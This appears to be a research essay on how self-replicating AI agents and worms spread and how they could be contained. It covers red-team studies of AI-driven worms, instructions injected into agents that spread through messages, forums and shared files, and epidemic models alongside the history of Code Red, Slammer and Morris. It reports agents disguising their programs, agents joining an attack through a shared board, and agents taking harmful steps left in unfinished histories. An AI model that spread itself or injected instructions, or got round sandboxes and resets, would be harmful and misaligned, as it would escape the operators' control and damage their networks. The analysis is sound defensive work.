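A worm that carries its own model needs hardware to run it on. Cheap connected devices are an obvious candidate, since they have hosted ordinary worms such as Mirai. To see how modest the hardware could be, Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 500-token reply would take over 20 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the researchers set up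 the model themselves, so the test shows only that such hardware can run it.

The researchers tested spread separately, on eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. An agent using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to install a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Here too, the agent did not copy its own model. Saxton (2026) recounts in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers had left a maintenance connection on the devices without a password and consider the results an upper bound. Saxton also quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

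Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman predicted from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They expect a replicator on devices running such models to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point. It could also improve as it spread. According to 华尔街见闻, when one generation passed its troubleshooting notes to the next, the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

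The model's speed hardly matters for an agent's incidental code, since a plain script can run on a TV box without a model. The practical concern is that a company's network may include cameras, televisions and printers that nobody monitors or updates, and an agent's code may be able to reach them if the agent's machine can.

### Easy targets, absent defenders and large files

The most serious objection is that the researchers planted the vulnerabilities. Every machine in the Toronto network had a weakness, and every Palisade server kept its login details where the web application could reach them, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. Guan and colleagues reply that they took their weaknesses from standard catalogues of what attackers exploit, and that they were testing whether a worm could reason its way into varied machines rather than find the few weak ones in a well-kept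 network. Air and colleagues similarly say that their contribution is the replication after the break-in, and that hacking ability is improving anyway. These replies adequately defend the claim that such worms are possible, but they do not help predict how fast one would spread in a real company. A worm that needs hundreds of queries to investigate each machine would waste most of them if only one machine in 20 were vulnerable.

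The test networks also had no active defenders. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or other endpoint protection, and the Palisade servers had no intrusion detection. The Toronto worm left consistent traces, such as repeated logins with the same credentials on different machines, and a competent security team would have had a good chance of noticing them. Guan and colleagues point out that they chose not to make the worm hide, so its visibility is little guide to how visible a worm would be if its author wanted to avoid detection. That caution applies less when an agent writes self-propagating code incidentally, because the agent may have no reason to hide it, although some agents in Anthropic's turf war did disguise their programs.

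Model size hinders some worms more than others. Copying the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B takes at least 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit one. Such a transfer should stand out on an ordinary office network. Air and colleagues reply that large model files are normal traffic on networks used for machine learning, which are also where the GPUs are, and that their agents varied how they moved the files. They agree that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck for now.

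Smaller models weaken this objection but are much less dependable. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model, compressed to 768 megabytes, on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Outside experts have mostly treated the results as an early warning. Page interviewed an expert named Watkins about the Palisade work for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Watkins considers self-replication probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen credentials and ordinary attacks on vulnerable software. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the Toronto worm was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Lie did not work on the study but gave feedback on the manuscript, so his opinion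 is not fully independent.

### Programs without a model

None of these four studies measured the spread of a plain program that an agent had written. The nearest evidence is a test of whether models can write one, described in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Researchers asked a range of models for a self-replicating program. Five of nine flagship models wrote one that made a working copy, which then made another. So did two open-weight models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but none of the smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers. The only refusal came from a provider's content filter, which blocked one request.

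Many agents in use today could therefore probably write self-replicating code if they tried. How far the code spread would depend mostly on what the agent's machine could already reach, because a fixed program cannot devise a new way into an unfamiliar system. Patches and separate passwords for each machine should work better against such a program than they would have against the Toronto worm. The program could still spread much faster than that worm, because it would not have to query a model at every machine.

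## Calculating how fast a worm spreads and how soon it must be stopped

How long a defender can afford to take depends on how quickly infections multiply, and researchers usually estimate that with a model from the study of infectious disease. Suppose that $N$ machines are vulnerable to a worm and that the worm has infected a fraction $i$ of them. Early on, each infected machine infects $\beta$ others per hour. Later, some of its attempts land on machines the worm already holds, and only a fraction $1-i$ of them produce anything new. The infected fraction therefore grows at the rate

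$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta i(1-i).$$

Dividing both sides by $i(1-i)$ and integrating gives $\ln\frac{i}{1-i}=\beta(t-T)$, where $T$ is the moment at which the worm holds half of the vulnerable machines. Solving for $i$ gives the logistic curve,

$$i(t)=\frac{e^{\beta(t-T)}}{1+e^{\beta(t-T)}},$$

which looks like a stretched S. At the bottom of the S, $1-i$ is nearly 1, so growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every $\ln 2/\beta$ hours. This is the doubling time. At the top the curve flattens because few targets remain.

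Most of the time a defender has to stop a worm comes early in its spread, when little seems to be happening. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that starts on one of them takes about 15 doubling times to infect the first 10%, and then only about six more to go from 10% to 90%.

For a worm that probes internet addresses at random, $\beta$ is easy to work out. The older and still common kind of address (IPv4) allows $2^{32}$ possibilities, about 4.3 billion, so one probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability $p=N/2^{32}$. A machine that sends $r$ probes per hour then has

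$$\beta=rp=\frac{rN}{2^{32}}.$$

Patching half of the vulnerable machines doubles the doubling time, exactly as halving the worm's probing speed would.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, according to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003). In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the logistic curve to the number of probes that reached one organisation each hour and got a $\beta$ of 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling time of about 23 minutes. They counted probes rather than distinct attacking machines because a newly infected machine takes a while to probe any particular site, so the number of machines seen there lags behind the true total.

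The formula for $\beta$ also gives 1.8 per hour for Code Red, using 360,000 vulnerable machines and the measured rate of six probes per second in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005). That implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts it at 37 minutes. Estimates can differ by more than half even for a well-observed outbreak, and it is safer to plan around the shorter one.

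An earlier version of Code Red started its random number generator from the same value on every machine, so all the copies tried the same addresses, and the worm spread linearly and never got far. The later version shut itself off at midnight UTC and revived on 1 August, when Staniford and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only 0.7 per hour. The doubling time had risen to about an hour. The code had not changed, so the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen to about 40% of its earlier level as people fixed them over those eleven days.

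Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had existed for months. It fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so only the infected machine's internet connection limited its speed, whereas Code Red had to wait for each target to answer or time out. Early on, an infected machine sent about 4,000 probes per second on average. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds if 75,000 machines were vulnerable, the lowest number consistent with the data, and 6 seconds if there were 120,000, as Sellke and colleagues assume. The logistic fit in *Inside the Slammer Worm* has a $\beta$ of 6.7 per minute, which implies a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The same researchers' first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives 8.5 seconds.

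After about three minutes, Slammer began to spread more slowly than the curve predicted, because it had filled the network's links and its copies were competing for bandwidth. The worm was sending 55 million probes per second worldwide, whereas 75,000 machines at their early rate would have sent 300 million. It still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, which was fast for a human response, and Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a channel that little else needed. By then it had infected almost every machine it could, so the filters relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections.

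### Human response and congestion

In the logistic model, the number of infected machines never falls. Yet Code Red's probes declined during the last hours of 19 July, before its programmed stop, and more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped sending probes by midnight. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) explains the decline with a two-factor model. The first factor is that people cleaned infected machines and patched or disconnected vulnerable ones. The second is that the flood of probes to unusual addresses overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm.

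Let $I$ be the number of machines currently spreading the worm, $R$ the number that people have cleaned or cut off after infection, and $Q$ the number they have protected before infection. The number still open to infection is $S=N-I-R-Q$. With $\beta$ scaled as above, the model is

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta(t)\frac{S}{N}I-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I,$$

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\mu\frac{S(I+R)}{N},\qquad \beta(t)=\beta_0\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)^{\eta}.$$

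Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which people deal with infected machines. The equation for $Q$ has the same form as an epidemic equation because Zou and colleagues assume that awareness grows with the number of machines the worm has ever infected. The exponent $\eta$ sets how strongly congestion slows the worm.

The outbreak grows only while $\beta(t)S/N$ exceeds $\gamma$. At the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still open to infection, the ratio $\beta_0/\gamma$ is the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The values that Zou and colleagues chose for Code Red give a reproduction number of 16, so people would have had to clean machines 16 times as fast to stop the worm at the outset by cleaning alone.

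The two models differ most in the later stages. At 19:00 UTC on 19 July, the logistic fit puts Code Red on about 98% of the vulnerable machines, and the two-factor model puts it on about 60%. The second figure fits the falling probe counts much better, but Zou and colleagues chose their parameters afterwards to match the data, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to set them in advance. The difference matters little for planning a fast response, since both factors are weak until an outbreak is large. People also don't patch faster because a worm spreads faster, so $\gamma$ and $\mu$ were practically zero during the ten minutes that mattered against Slammer.

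### How fast a defence must react

*Internet Quarantine* took up the planning question directly. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second from each infected one. That makes $\beta$ about 3 per hour and the doubling time about 14 minutes, somewhat faster than the real worm. They then gave the whole internet an automatic defence that acts after a fixed reaction time. They judged it by the infections after 24 hours, which they considered the least time in which motivated specialists could produce and distribute a cure. (After Code Red, most machines took sixteen days to get the patch.)

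Moore and colleagues also planned for outbreaks worse than the average. Rohloff and Basar stress that random scanning is a matter of chance, even if people fit a smooth curve to it, and a few lucky hits in the first minutes make a worm spread much faster. After four hours in 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had reached 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80% in 95 of them. Moore and colleagues used the limit that covered 95% of outbreaks throughout.

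The study compared two defences. One blocks the addresses of infected machines, and the other recognises the worm's content and drops any traffic that carries it. To keep the infection to 1% of the vulnerable machines, address blocking had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering had to take effect within two hours of the first infection.

A short calculation shows where both numbers come from. Under address blocking, every newly infected machine is a fresh problem, free to spread the worm until its own address reaches the list. If that takes a time $\tau$, the machine infects about $\beta\tau$ others first, so the outbreak shrinks only if

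$$\tau<\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

For the simulated worm, $1/\beta$ is 19.9 minutes. Content filtering stops every copy of the worm after a single detection, so the time limit is how long the whole outbreak takes to reach 1%. Starting from one machine, the logistic curve reaches 1% in about 2.7 hours. The two-hour figure is lower at least partly because it requires 95% confidence.

Both time limits are shorter for faster worms. Moore and colleagues found that holding the infection to 10% at 100 probes per second required filtering by address within 3 minutes or by content within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. Slammer had fewer targets than Code Red, but it probed so fast that it corresponds to roughly 830 probes per second in this simulation. Many sites put filters in place within the hour, but that was up to 30 times as long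 as they had.

All of this assumes that every machine takes part. For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues mapped 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected onto the separately run networks that make up the internet. They kept the worm at its original speed and started content filtering after two hours. When 75% of these networks filtered traffic at their customers' borders, the worm still reached over a quarter of the machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the worm below 5% of them, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest alone are on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

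Against a worm that sent 100 probes per second, filtering by the top 100 providers could not keep the infection below 18%, however soon the filtering began. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths that the filters did not cover. Their table gives 0.3% for paths between networks and 1.1% for paths between individual machines, and the larger figure makes the result easier to understand. Many of the uncovered paths probably ran inside single networks. If a network contains 10% of the vulnerable machines, the pairs inside it make up only 1% of all pairs. Yet the worm spreads inside that network at a tenth of full speed, doubling every 14 minutes in this case, and that traffic never passes through a filter at the border. A company that guards its connection to the internet but leaves its internal network flat has the same problem.

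### Limiting how many targets each copy can try

Sellke and colleagues asked how many targets a copy may try before the outbreak sustains itself, which removes time from the problem. They treat the early spread as a branching process, in which each infected machine produces a random number of new infections and those form the next generation. If each copy can make at most $M$ tries and each try succeeds with probability $p$, then one infection causes $Mp$ new ones on average. After $n$ generations, one initial infection has led to an average of $(Mp)^n$ in the current generation. The outbreak is certain to die out if and only if $Mp$ is at most 1, or

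$$M\le\frac{1}{p}.$$

Even if each copy of a worm infects more than one other machine on average, the worm may die out by chance. If the average is two, an outbreak that starts on one machine dies out about one time in five.

For Code Red, $p$ is $360{,}000/2^{32}$, or about 0.000084, so the limit is about 11,900 tries per copy. For Slammer, with 120,000 vulnerable machines, it is about 35,800. A defender would want to stay well below the limit, because an outbreak that eventually dies out can still infect many machines. When the reproduction number $\lambda=Mp$ is less than 1, an outbreak that begins with $I_0$ infected machines infects $I_0/(1-\lambda)$ in total on average. If Code Red started on ten machines and each copy were allowed 10,000 tries, it would infect about 60 machines in total on average and, with 99% probability, fewer than 360. With 5,000 tries per copy, the total would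 be at most 27 in 95% of outbreaks.

Capping the number of distinct addresses a computer can contact each month is attractive because normal computers contact few new ones. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They found that 97% had contacted fewer than 100 distinct addresses and the busiest had contacted about 4,000, so none would have reached a cap of 5,000 a month. Because the cap counts the total, it also catches a worm that probes slowly enough to stay under a limit on connections per second. However, something has to take a machine off the network for checking when it reaches the cap, and Sellke and colleagues concede that the scheme may need to cover every machine to work at its best. Their proof covers only worms that choose addresses uniformly at random.

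That last condition is the important one for code that an agent leaves behind. The limit is generous because random probing mostly hits nothing, which makes $p$ tiny. Code that reads a list of machines from the computer it is on doesn't have to probe at random. If every machine on the list accepts the same credential, $p$ is 1 and the limit falls from 11,900 tries to one. At the 39% success rate of the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the limit would be two. A cap of 5,000 would never trigger in a company with 500 machines, even if the worm infected all of them.

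The Morris worm was already using lists of targets in 1988. It took addresses from its victims at a time when so few were in use that random probing would have found little. Lists also remove the slow start that gives defenders most of their time. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that sent 100 probes per second and infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in just under an hour. With a list of 10,000 initial targets and less duplicated probing, it took about 15 minutes.

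A cap on tries is therefore the wrong tool inside an organisation, but separate credentials and network segmentation would help. If a copy can reach $L$ machines and succeeds against each with probability $p$, its reproduction number is at most $pL$. Suppose that code lands on a server that can reach 40 others and finds a password valid on all of them. The reproduction number starts at 40, and the worm could take the whole group in one generation. Separate credentials might cut $p$ to 1 in 100 and the reproduction number to 0.4. Segmentation that leaves only two machines within reach would cut the number to 2 even with the shared password, which would slow the worm but not stop it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an organisation should reduce both $p$ and $L$.

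### The speed of the Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues did not report a growth rate for their AI-driven worm, but we can estimate a rough one from their results. In seven days the worm spread from one machine to an average of 21.4, including the first. That is $\log_2 21.4$, or about 4.4 doublings, so the doubling time was about 38 hours (168 hours divided by 4.4).

This figure understates the early speed, because there were only 33 machines to infect. By the end of the week the worm was running out of targets, and the ones left were the hardest to infect, so the last days lower the average. Fitting the logistic curve to the same start and end points, with 34 machines in total, corrects for the falling number of targets. It gives a $\beta$ of about 0.024 per hour and a doubling time of 29 hours. The worm held about half the network after five days, which suggests that even this estimate is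 too slow. Fitting the curve to that point instead of the end point gives a doubling time of 23 hours.

| Worm | Doubling time | Time for one infection to become about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, first report | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red, fit by Staniford and colleagues | 23 minutes | 4 hours |
| Code Red, *Inside the Slammer Worm* | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Toronto worm, corrected for saturation | 29 hours | 12 days |
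| Toronto worm, plain average | 38 hours | 16 days |

The last column assumes that growth stays exponential for ten doublings, which for the Toronto worm is a large extrapolation from a small and easy network. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If growth does stay exponential, a worm that doubles every 38 hours grows about 80-fold in that time, and one that doubles every 29 hours grows about 300-fold.

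Another problem with any doubling time here is that the growth may never have been exponential. Guan and colleagues describe it as linear at first and then slowing. One possible reason is that the shared pool of graphics processors could handle only about ten model queries at a time for each run, so beyond some point additional copies would have had to wait. Bandwidth limited Slammer in a similar way. A worm that kept capturing processors would raise its own limit as it spread, and one that started with a single processor might begin more slowly than the Toronto worm did.

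### Assumptions that fail when code adapts

In the models above, $N$ is a fixed group of machines that share a flaw. A patch worked so well against Code Red's return in August because its targets had the same flaw. Against a worm that devises an attack for each target, the same amount of patching removes fewer machines from the group, so the patching term in the two-factor model would be much smaller. The group can also grow during an outbreak when somebody publishes a new vulnerability.

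There is also no single $\beta$. A worm infects the easiest machines first, so a rate measured in the first days would overestimate the later spread. The rate can jump upwards if copies share what they learn, as the Toronto worm's did with passwords. One discovery then raises the chance of success on many machines at once, which breaks the branching process's assumption that infections are independent. Working out an attack also takes time, whereas the simulations in *Internet Quarantine* count a machine as infected as soon as a probe arrives.

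The classic models also assume that a cleaned machine stays clean. This is reasonable when the worm exploits only one flaw and cleaning includes patching it. But a surviving copy of an adaptive worm could reinfect the machine by another route, so models that let recovered machines become susceptible again describe adaptive worms better.

The most serious failure concerns content filtering, which outperformed address blocking because one signature matched every copy. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its content with each infection, the filter would need a new signature each time and would do no better than address blocking. A worm that writes new attacks as it spreads comes close to that case, unless some part of its code or traffic stays constant. The defender then has to isolate each infected machine within $1/\beta$, which is about 42 hours with the corrected Toronto estimate,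 compared with 20 minutes for Code Red. But the Toronto worm gained a new machine about every seven hours over its first five days, and if the first machine alone could keep up that pace, a defender would have to isolate it within seven hours to stop the outbreak at that machine.

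## Spread from agent to agent through messages and shared memory

Instructions that spread from agent to agent may tell each agent to run a program as well as to pass them on. Deleting the instructions from an agent doesn't make that agent harder to infect again, because it may accept them from the next message or shared file. As with adaptive worms, a model of this spread therefore has to allow for reinfection.

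### Reinfection and the threshold

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model returns every cleaned agent to the group that can catch the infection. Let $i$ be the fraction of agents that carry the instructions. In each cycle, which might be one round of messages, an infected agent contacts $k$ others, and each contact with a clean agent succeeds with probability $\beta$. (In the worm models, $\beta$ was a rate per hour.) Operators clean a fraction $\gamma$ of the infected agents per cycle. The change in one cycle is

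$$\Delta i = k\beta\, i(1-i) - \gamma i.$$

Without cleaning, this is the logistic model again. It is a mean-field model, which means that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. While few agents are infected, $1-i$ is nearly 1, so the spread dies out if

$$k\beta < \gamma.$$

An infected agent stays infected for $1/\gamma$ cycles on average, so its reproduction number is $k\beta/\gamma$, which the condition requires to be below 1. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) gives the classical formula in the same form, as the product of the chance of transmission per contact, the duration of infection and the average number of contacts.

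Above the threshold, the infection persists and settles at the level where new infections balance cleaning, $i^*=1-\gamma/(k\beta)$. Operators could then go on cleaning the same agents indefinitely.

### AgentWorm: what was measured and what was assumed

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the SIS model to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that keep their settings between sessions and exchange messages. On an isolated testbed, they tested whether an agent would save harmful instructions in its own configuration file, carry them out after a restart, and pass them on in a later conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three happened. Overall, 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

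Those rates were measured, but to project them onto 40,000 agents, Zhang, Wei and colleagues assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle ($k=5$) and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle ($\gamma=0.05$). In their 90 trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the instructions itself, so all cleaning would have to come from outside.

The paper uses two different reproduction numbers. The first is $k$ times the success rate, which gives 2.0 to 4.2. This leaves out cleaning, so it is the number of new infections per cycle, and a value above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, although the paper claims that it does. The second is

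$$\frac{\ln(1+k\beta)}{-\ln(1-\gamma)},$$

which gives 21 to 32. The simpler $k\beta/\gamma$ would give 40 to 84. It is higher because the logarithmic version lets newly infected agents start infecting others within the same cycle, and so attributes fewer infections to each agent directly.

All of these numbers are above 1, so the choice hardly matters when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and the projection ends with 95–97% of agents infected. The choice matters more at higher cleaning rates. With half of the infected agents cleaned per cycle, the projection still has 37–58% infected, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. But their second formula falls below 1 once $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $k\beta$, which requires cleaning more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. Cleaning at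 that rate would be very demanding, but it is possible in the model.

The measured 40% success rate may also not be the right $\beta$. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and on the first attempt the attack succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time. At five contacts, that means 1.1 new infections per cycle instead of 2.0. But an agent can refuse to run the harmful command and still pass the instructions on. Kimi-K2.5 passed them on in 55% of trials, so 40% may be too low for predicting spread.

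The same distinction explains why OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the spread but its built-in restriction on shell commands didn't. With shell commands restricted, the harmful command never ran, but agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, almost as often as without the restriction. The sandbox stopped the spread in every trial because it discards changes to the configuration file when the session ends. Written warnings reduced the spread but didn't stop it. The strongest warning the researchers found in public use cut the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models, which at five contacts still leaves 1.85 new infections per cycle. None of the 82 public configuration files they could parse had the sandbox switched on.

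### How much cleaning is enough

Suppose operators reset agents on a rolling schedule. Each infected agent makes its contacts before its reset, and the agents it infects make theirs in the next cycle. With $k=5$ contacts per cycle and $\beta=0.4$, each infected agent infects two others on average before it is reset. Resetting every agent once per cycle fails to stop the spread, because $k\beta$ is 2.0 and $\gamma$, the fraction of agents reset per cycle, cannot exceed 1. With one contact per cycle, $k\beta$ is 0.4, and resetting more than 40% of agents per cycle is enough.

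The timing of the reset makes a large difference. If the reset comes at the end of the cycle and also reaches newly infected agents, the number infected changes by a factor of $(1+k\beta)(1-\gamma)$ per cycle. The last column shows the resulting lower thresholds for $\beta=0.4$.

| Contacts per cycle | New infections per cycle | Cleaning needed, rolling resets | Cleaning needed, end-of-cycle resets |
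|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | Impossible | More than 67% |
| 2 | 0.8 | More than 80% | More than 44% |
| 1 | 0.4 | More than 40% | More than 29% |

Operators should reset all agents at the same time if they can. In the model, this ends the spread, provided that no message, file or shared memory outside the agents still holds the instructions. If operators have to stagger the resets, they should first reduce the number of contacts between agents.

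### Forums and the shape of the network

Agents have the most contacts when they share a forum. If all $N$ agents read every post, one infected agent reaches $N-1$ others, so $k$ is practically the whole population. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculated the risk of an outbreak for a model that followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time, the lowest rate among the current frontier models they considered. With ten readers, one infected agent causes 1.07 new infections on average, and the chance of a lasting outbreak is 14%. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. The true rate of spread is probably lower, because an agent would also have to repost the instructions after following them.

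At that rate, a single post on a forum with 400 agents would infect about 43 of them at once, and defenders would lose the slow early phase of the spread. To stay below the threshold, the success rate would have to be under about one in 400, even if every agent were infectious for only one cycle. Making a model ten times as resistant doesn't reduce the spread if ten times as many agents read each post. Limiting how many agents one message can reach is easier to enforce, but operators have to know that the forum exists. OpenAI found that its agents had turned a shared package manager into an unintended message board, and METR (2026) described how agents came across the board and joined an attack.

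A bottleneck in the network can limit the spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief to spread. The belief spread much less when that agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, than when it could message everyone. Part of the difference may be because the researchers had refined the starting prompts in the open network. They also found that a brief warning made agents almost immune, while warnings worked far less well against AgentWorm. One likely reason is that their agents had to persuade one another of something odd, whereas AgentWorm's instructions looked like routine setup.

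Dividing agents into groups helps only if the links between the groups are weak enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Each infected agent in a networked group infects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated one. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others there and 0.55 in the networked group. An outbreak confined to either group would die out. But one infected networked agent leads to a total of $1/(1-0.75)=4$ infections in its group, including itself, and those four infect 1.6 isolated agents. Spread within the isolated group raises the 1.6 to $1.6/(1-0.45)\approx2.9$, and these infect 1.6 agents in the networked group. Each round trip produces more infections than it started with. In general, this happens when the product of the two cross-group numbers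 exceeds $(1-a)(1-d)$, where $a$ and $d$ are the numbers within each group.

*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) reports similar results from simulations in which a spreading rate high enough to sustain infection in only some communities still caused an outbreak across the whole network. Operators who test each team of agents separately could miss this risk.

### Files that outlast a reset

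Harmful instructions can spread between agents that never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants with private memories, connected only by the files their users exchanged. An assistant that reads a harmful file may save its instructions and reproduce them in files it writes later. In the three largest simulations, 30 assistants worked for up to 60 time steps, starting with three harmful files. The researchers ran each simulation once with each of four models and used the logs to trace which assistant infected which.

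Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.32 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 2.12 (Kimi-K2.6) others. For those infected in steps 16–30, the average was between 0.41 and 0.94, largely because fewer clean assistants remained. Because the researchers designed the schedule of file exchanges to keep outbreaks from simply dying out, the reproduction numbers above 1 are weak evidence about spread in a real office. The samples are also small. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and leaving it out lowers that model's early average to about 1.4.

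About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions, a pattern epidemiologists call superspreading. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception, with no assistant infecting more than three others. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Including the infections those assistants passed on, the file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections.

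Superspreading makes small outbreaks a poor guide to large ones. The researchers' pooled estimates are an early reproduction number of 1.66 and a dispersion parameter of 0.79, where values below 1 mean very uneven transmission. A branching process with those values predicts that about 64% of outbreaks starting with one assistant die out by chance. If every assistant were equally infectious and transmission were purely random, about 33% would. This rough calculation suggests that an operator who has seen two infections die out should not conclude that a third will.

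The simulations show why resetting an assistant's memory may not be enough, although they did not include resets. One chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. In another run, an assistant read a harmful file without adopting its instructions, but the file later reached three other assistants. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. A cleaning rate that covers only agents will therefore overstate how well the cleaning works. Operators also have to find and remove the files, and the most widely read ones are the best place to start.

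Two other defences look useful. A classifier that checked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. A strict egress allowlist would have blocked the outside server that the main attack relied on to restore its instructions whenever an assistant wrote a new file. Without the server, one harmful file still infected 21% of assistants in smaller simulations with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

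### Where the first infection comes from

In these studies, the researchers planted the first infection. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, consider how one might arise by accident. They distinguish mutation, in which an agent comes up with an unsafe plan during ordinary work, from contagion, in which another agent receives the plan and follows it. Recovery happens when an agent drops the plan or an operator isolates or resets it. If an affected agent passes its plan on at rate $\lambda$, recipients adopt it with probability $q$, and agents recover at rate $\gamma$, the reproduction number is

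$$R_0=\frac{\lambda q}{\gamma}.$$

The mutation rate does not appear in this formula. Training that makes unsafe plans rarer would make outbreaks less frequent, but it would not slow an outbreak that had already started unless it also made agents less willing to follow such plans.

Wu and colleagues measured something close to $q$. In 20 scenarios, they gave agents a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or an unfinished work history in which a previous agent was about to take the harmful step. In the main comparison of four models, agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks, 10–90% of direct requests, and 40–95% of unfinished histories. Each model had one run per scenario, so a model that took no harmful actions in the normal tasks could still have a true rate of almost 14%. A model with weakened safeguards wrote the histories, and no agent passed a plan on to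 a third agent. The contact rate, the recovery rate and $R_0$ remain unmeasured.

When the researchers shortened the histories, harm fell to between 0% and 20% in the two models they tested, and every harmful case involved a history that still contained a complete proposed action. It would be sensible for the harness to discard pending actions whenever a new agent takes over and require that agent to obtain fresh authorisation. The drop in harm should not count as recovery, however, because one of the two models never completed the task safely after a shortened history. It either ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

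Wu and colleagues also checked whether supposedly separate agents could reach each other. In the default setup of one coding-agent program, they passed data between two containers over a shared network. Disabling the receiving container's network stopped the transfer. They recommend that operators test for such paths by trying to send a harmless marker from one run to another, including between runs that do not overlap in time.

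## How earlier internet worms were contained

Epidemic models represent clean-up as a single rate. In real outbreaks, that rate depended on how soon people understood the worm and whether owners received and installed a fix. Defenders cleared the Morris worm from most sites in two days, but Conficker was still on nearly a million machines six years after defenders had cut it off from its author.

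### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It attacked two kinds of computer that ran versions of Berkeley Unix, spreading through software flaws, guessed passwords and trusted connections between machines on a local network. It destroyed no data, but some machines ran so many copies of it that they could do nothing else.

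The worm had a limit on reinfection. Each new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, the two chose at random which would quit. However, one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. This flaw alone meant that 100 successful infections of one machine would leave about 14 permanent copies, and the number would rise with further infections. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* adds that a copy chosen to quit did a lot more work first, and that new copies did not inherit their parents' records of which machines were already infected, so they kept attacking them. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, notes that the check could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, which weakened the limit when it was most needed.

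Spafford thought it unlikely that anyone had started the Morris worm by accident or meant it to stay small, though people often describe it as an experiment that went wrong. He reasoned that it was complicated to start and had no mechanism to stop it spreading. The overload it caused was more likely a mistake. Kelty notes in *The Morris Worm* that it made far more copies than Morris had estimated, and that the overload led people to detect it immediately. With a working limit on copying, the worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

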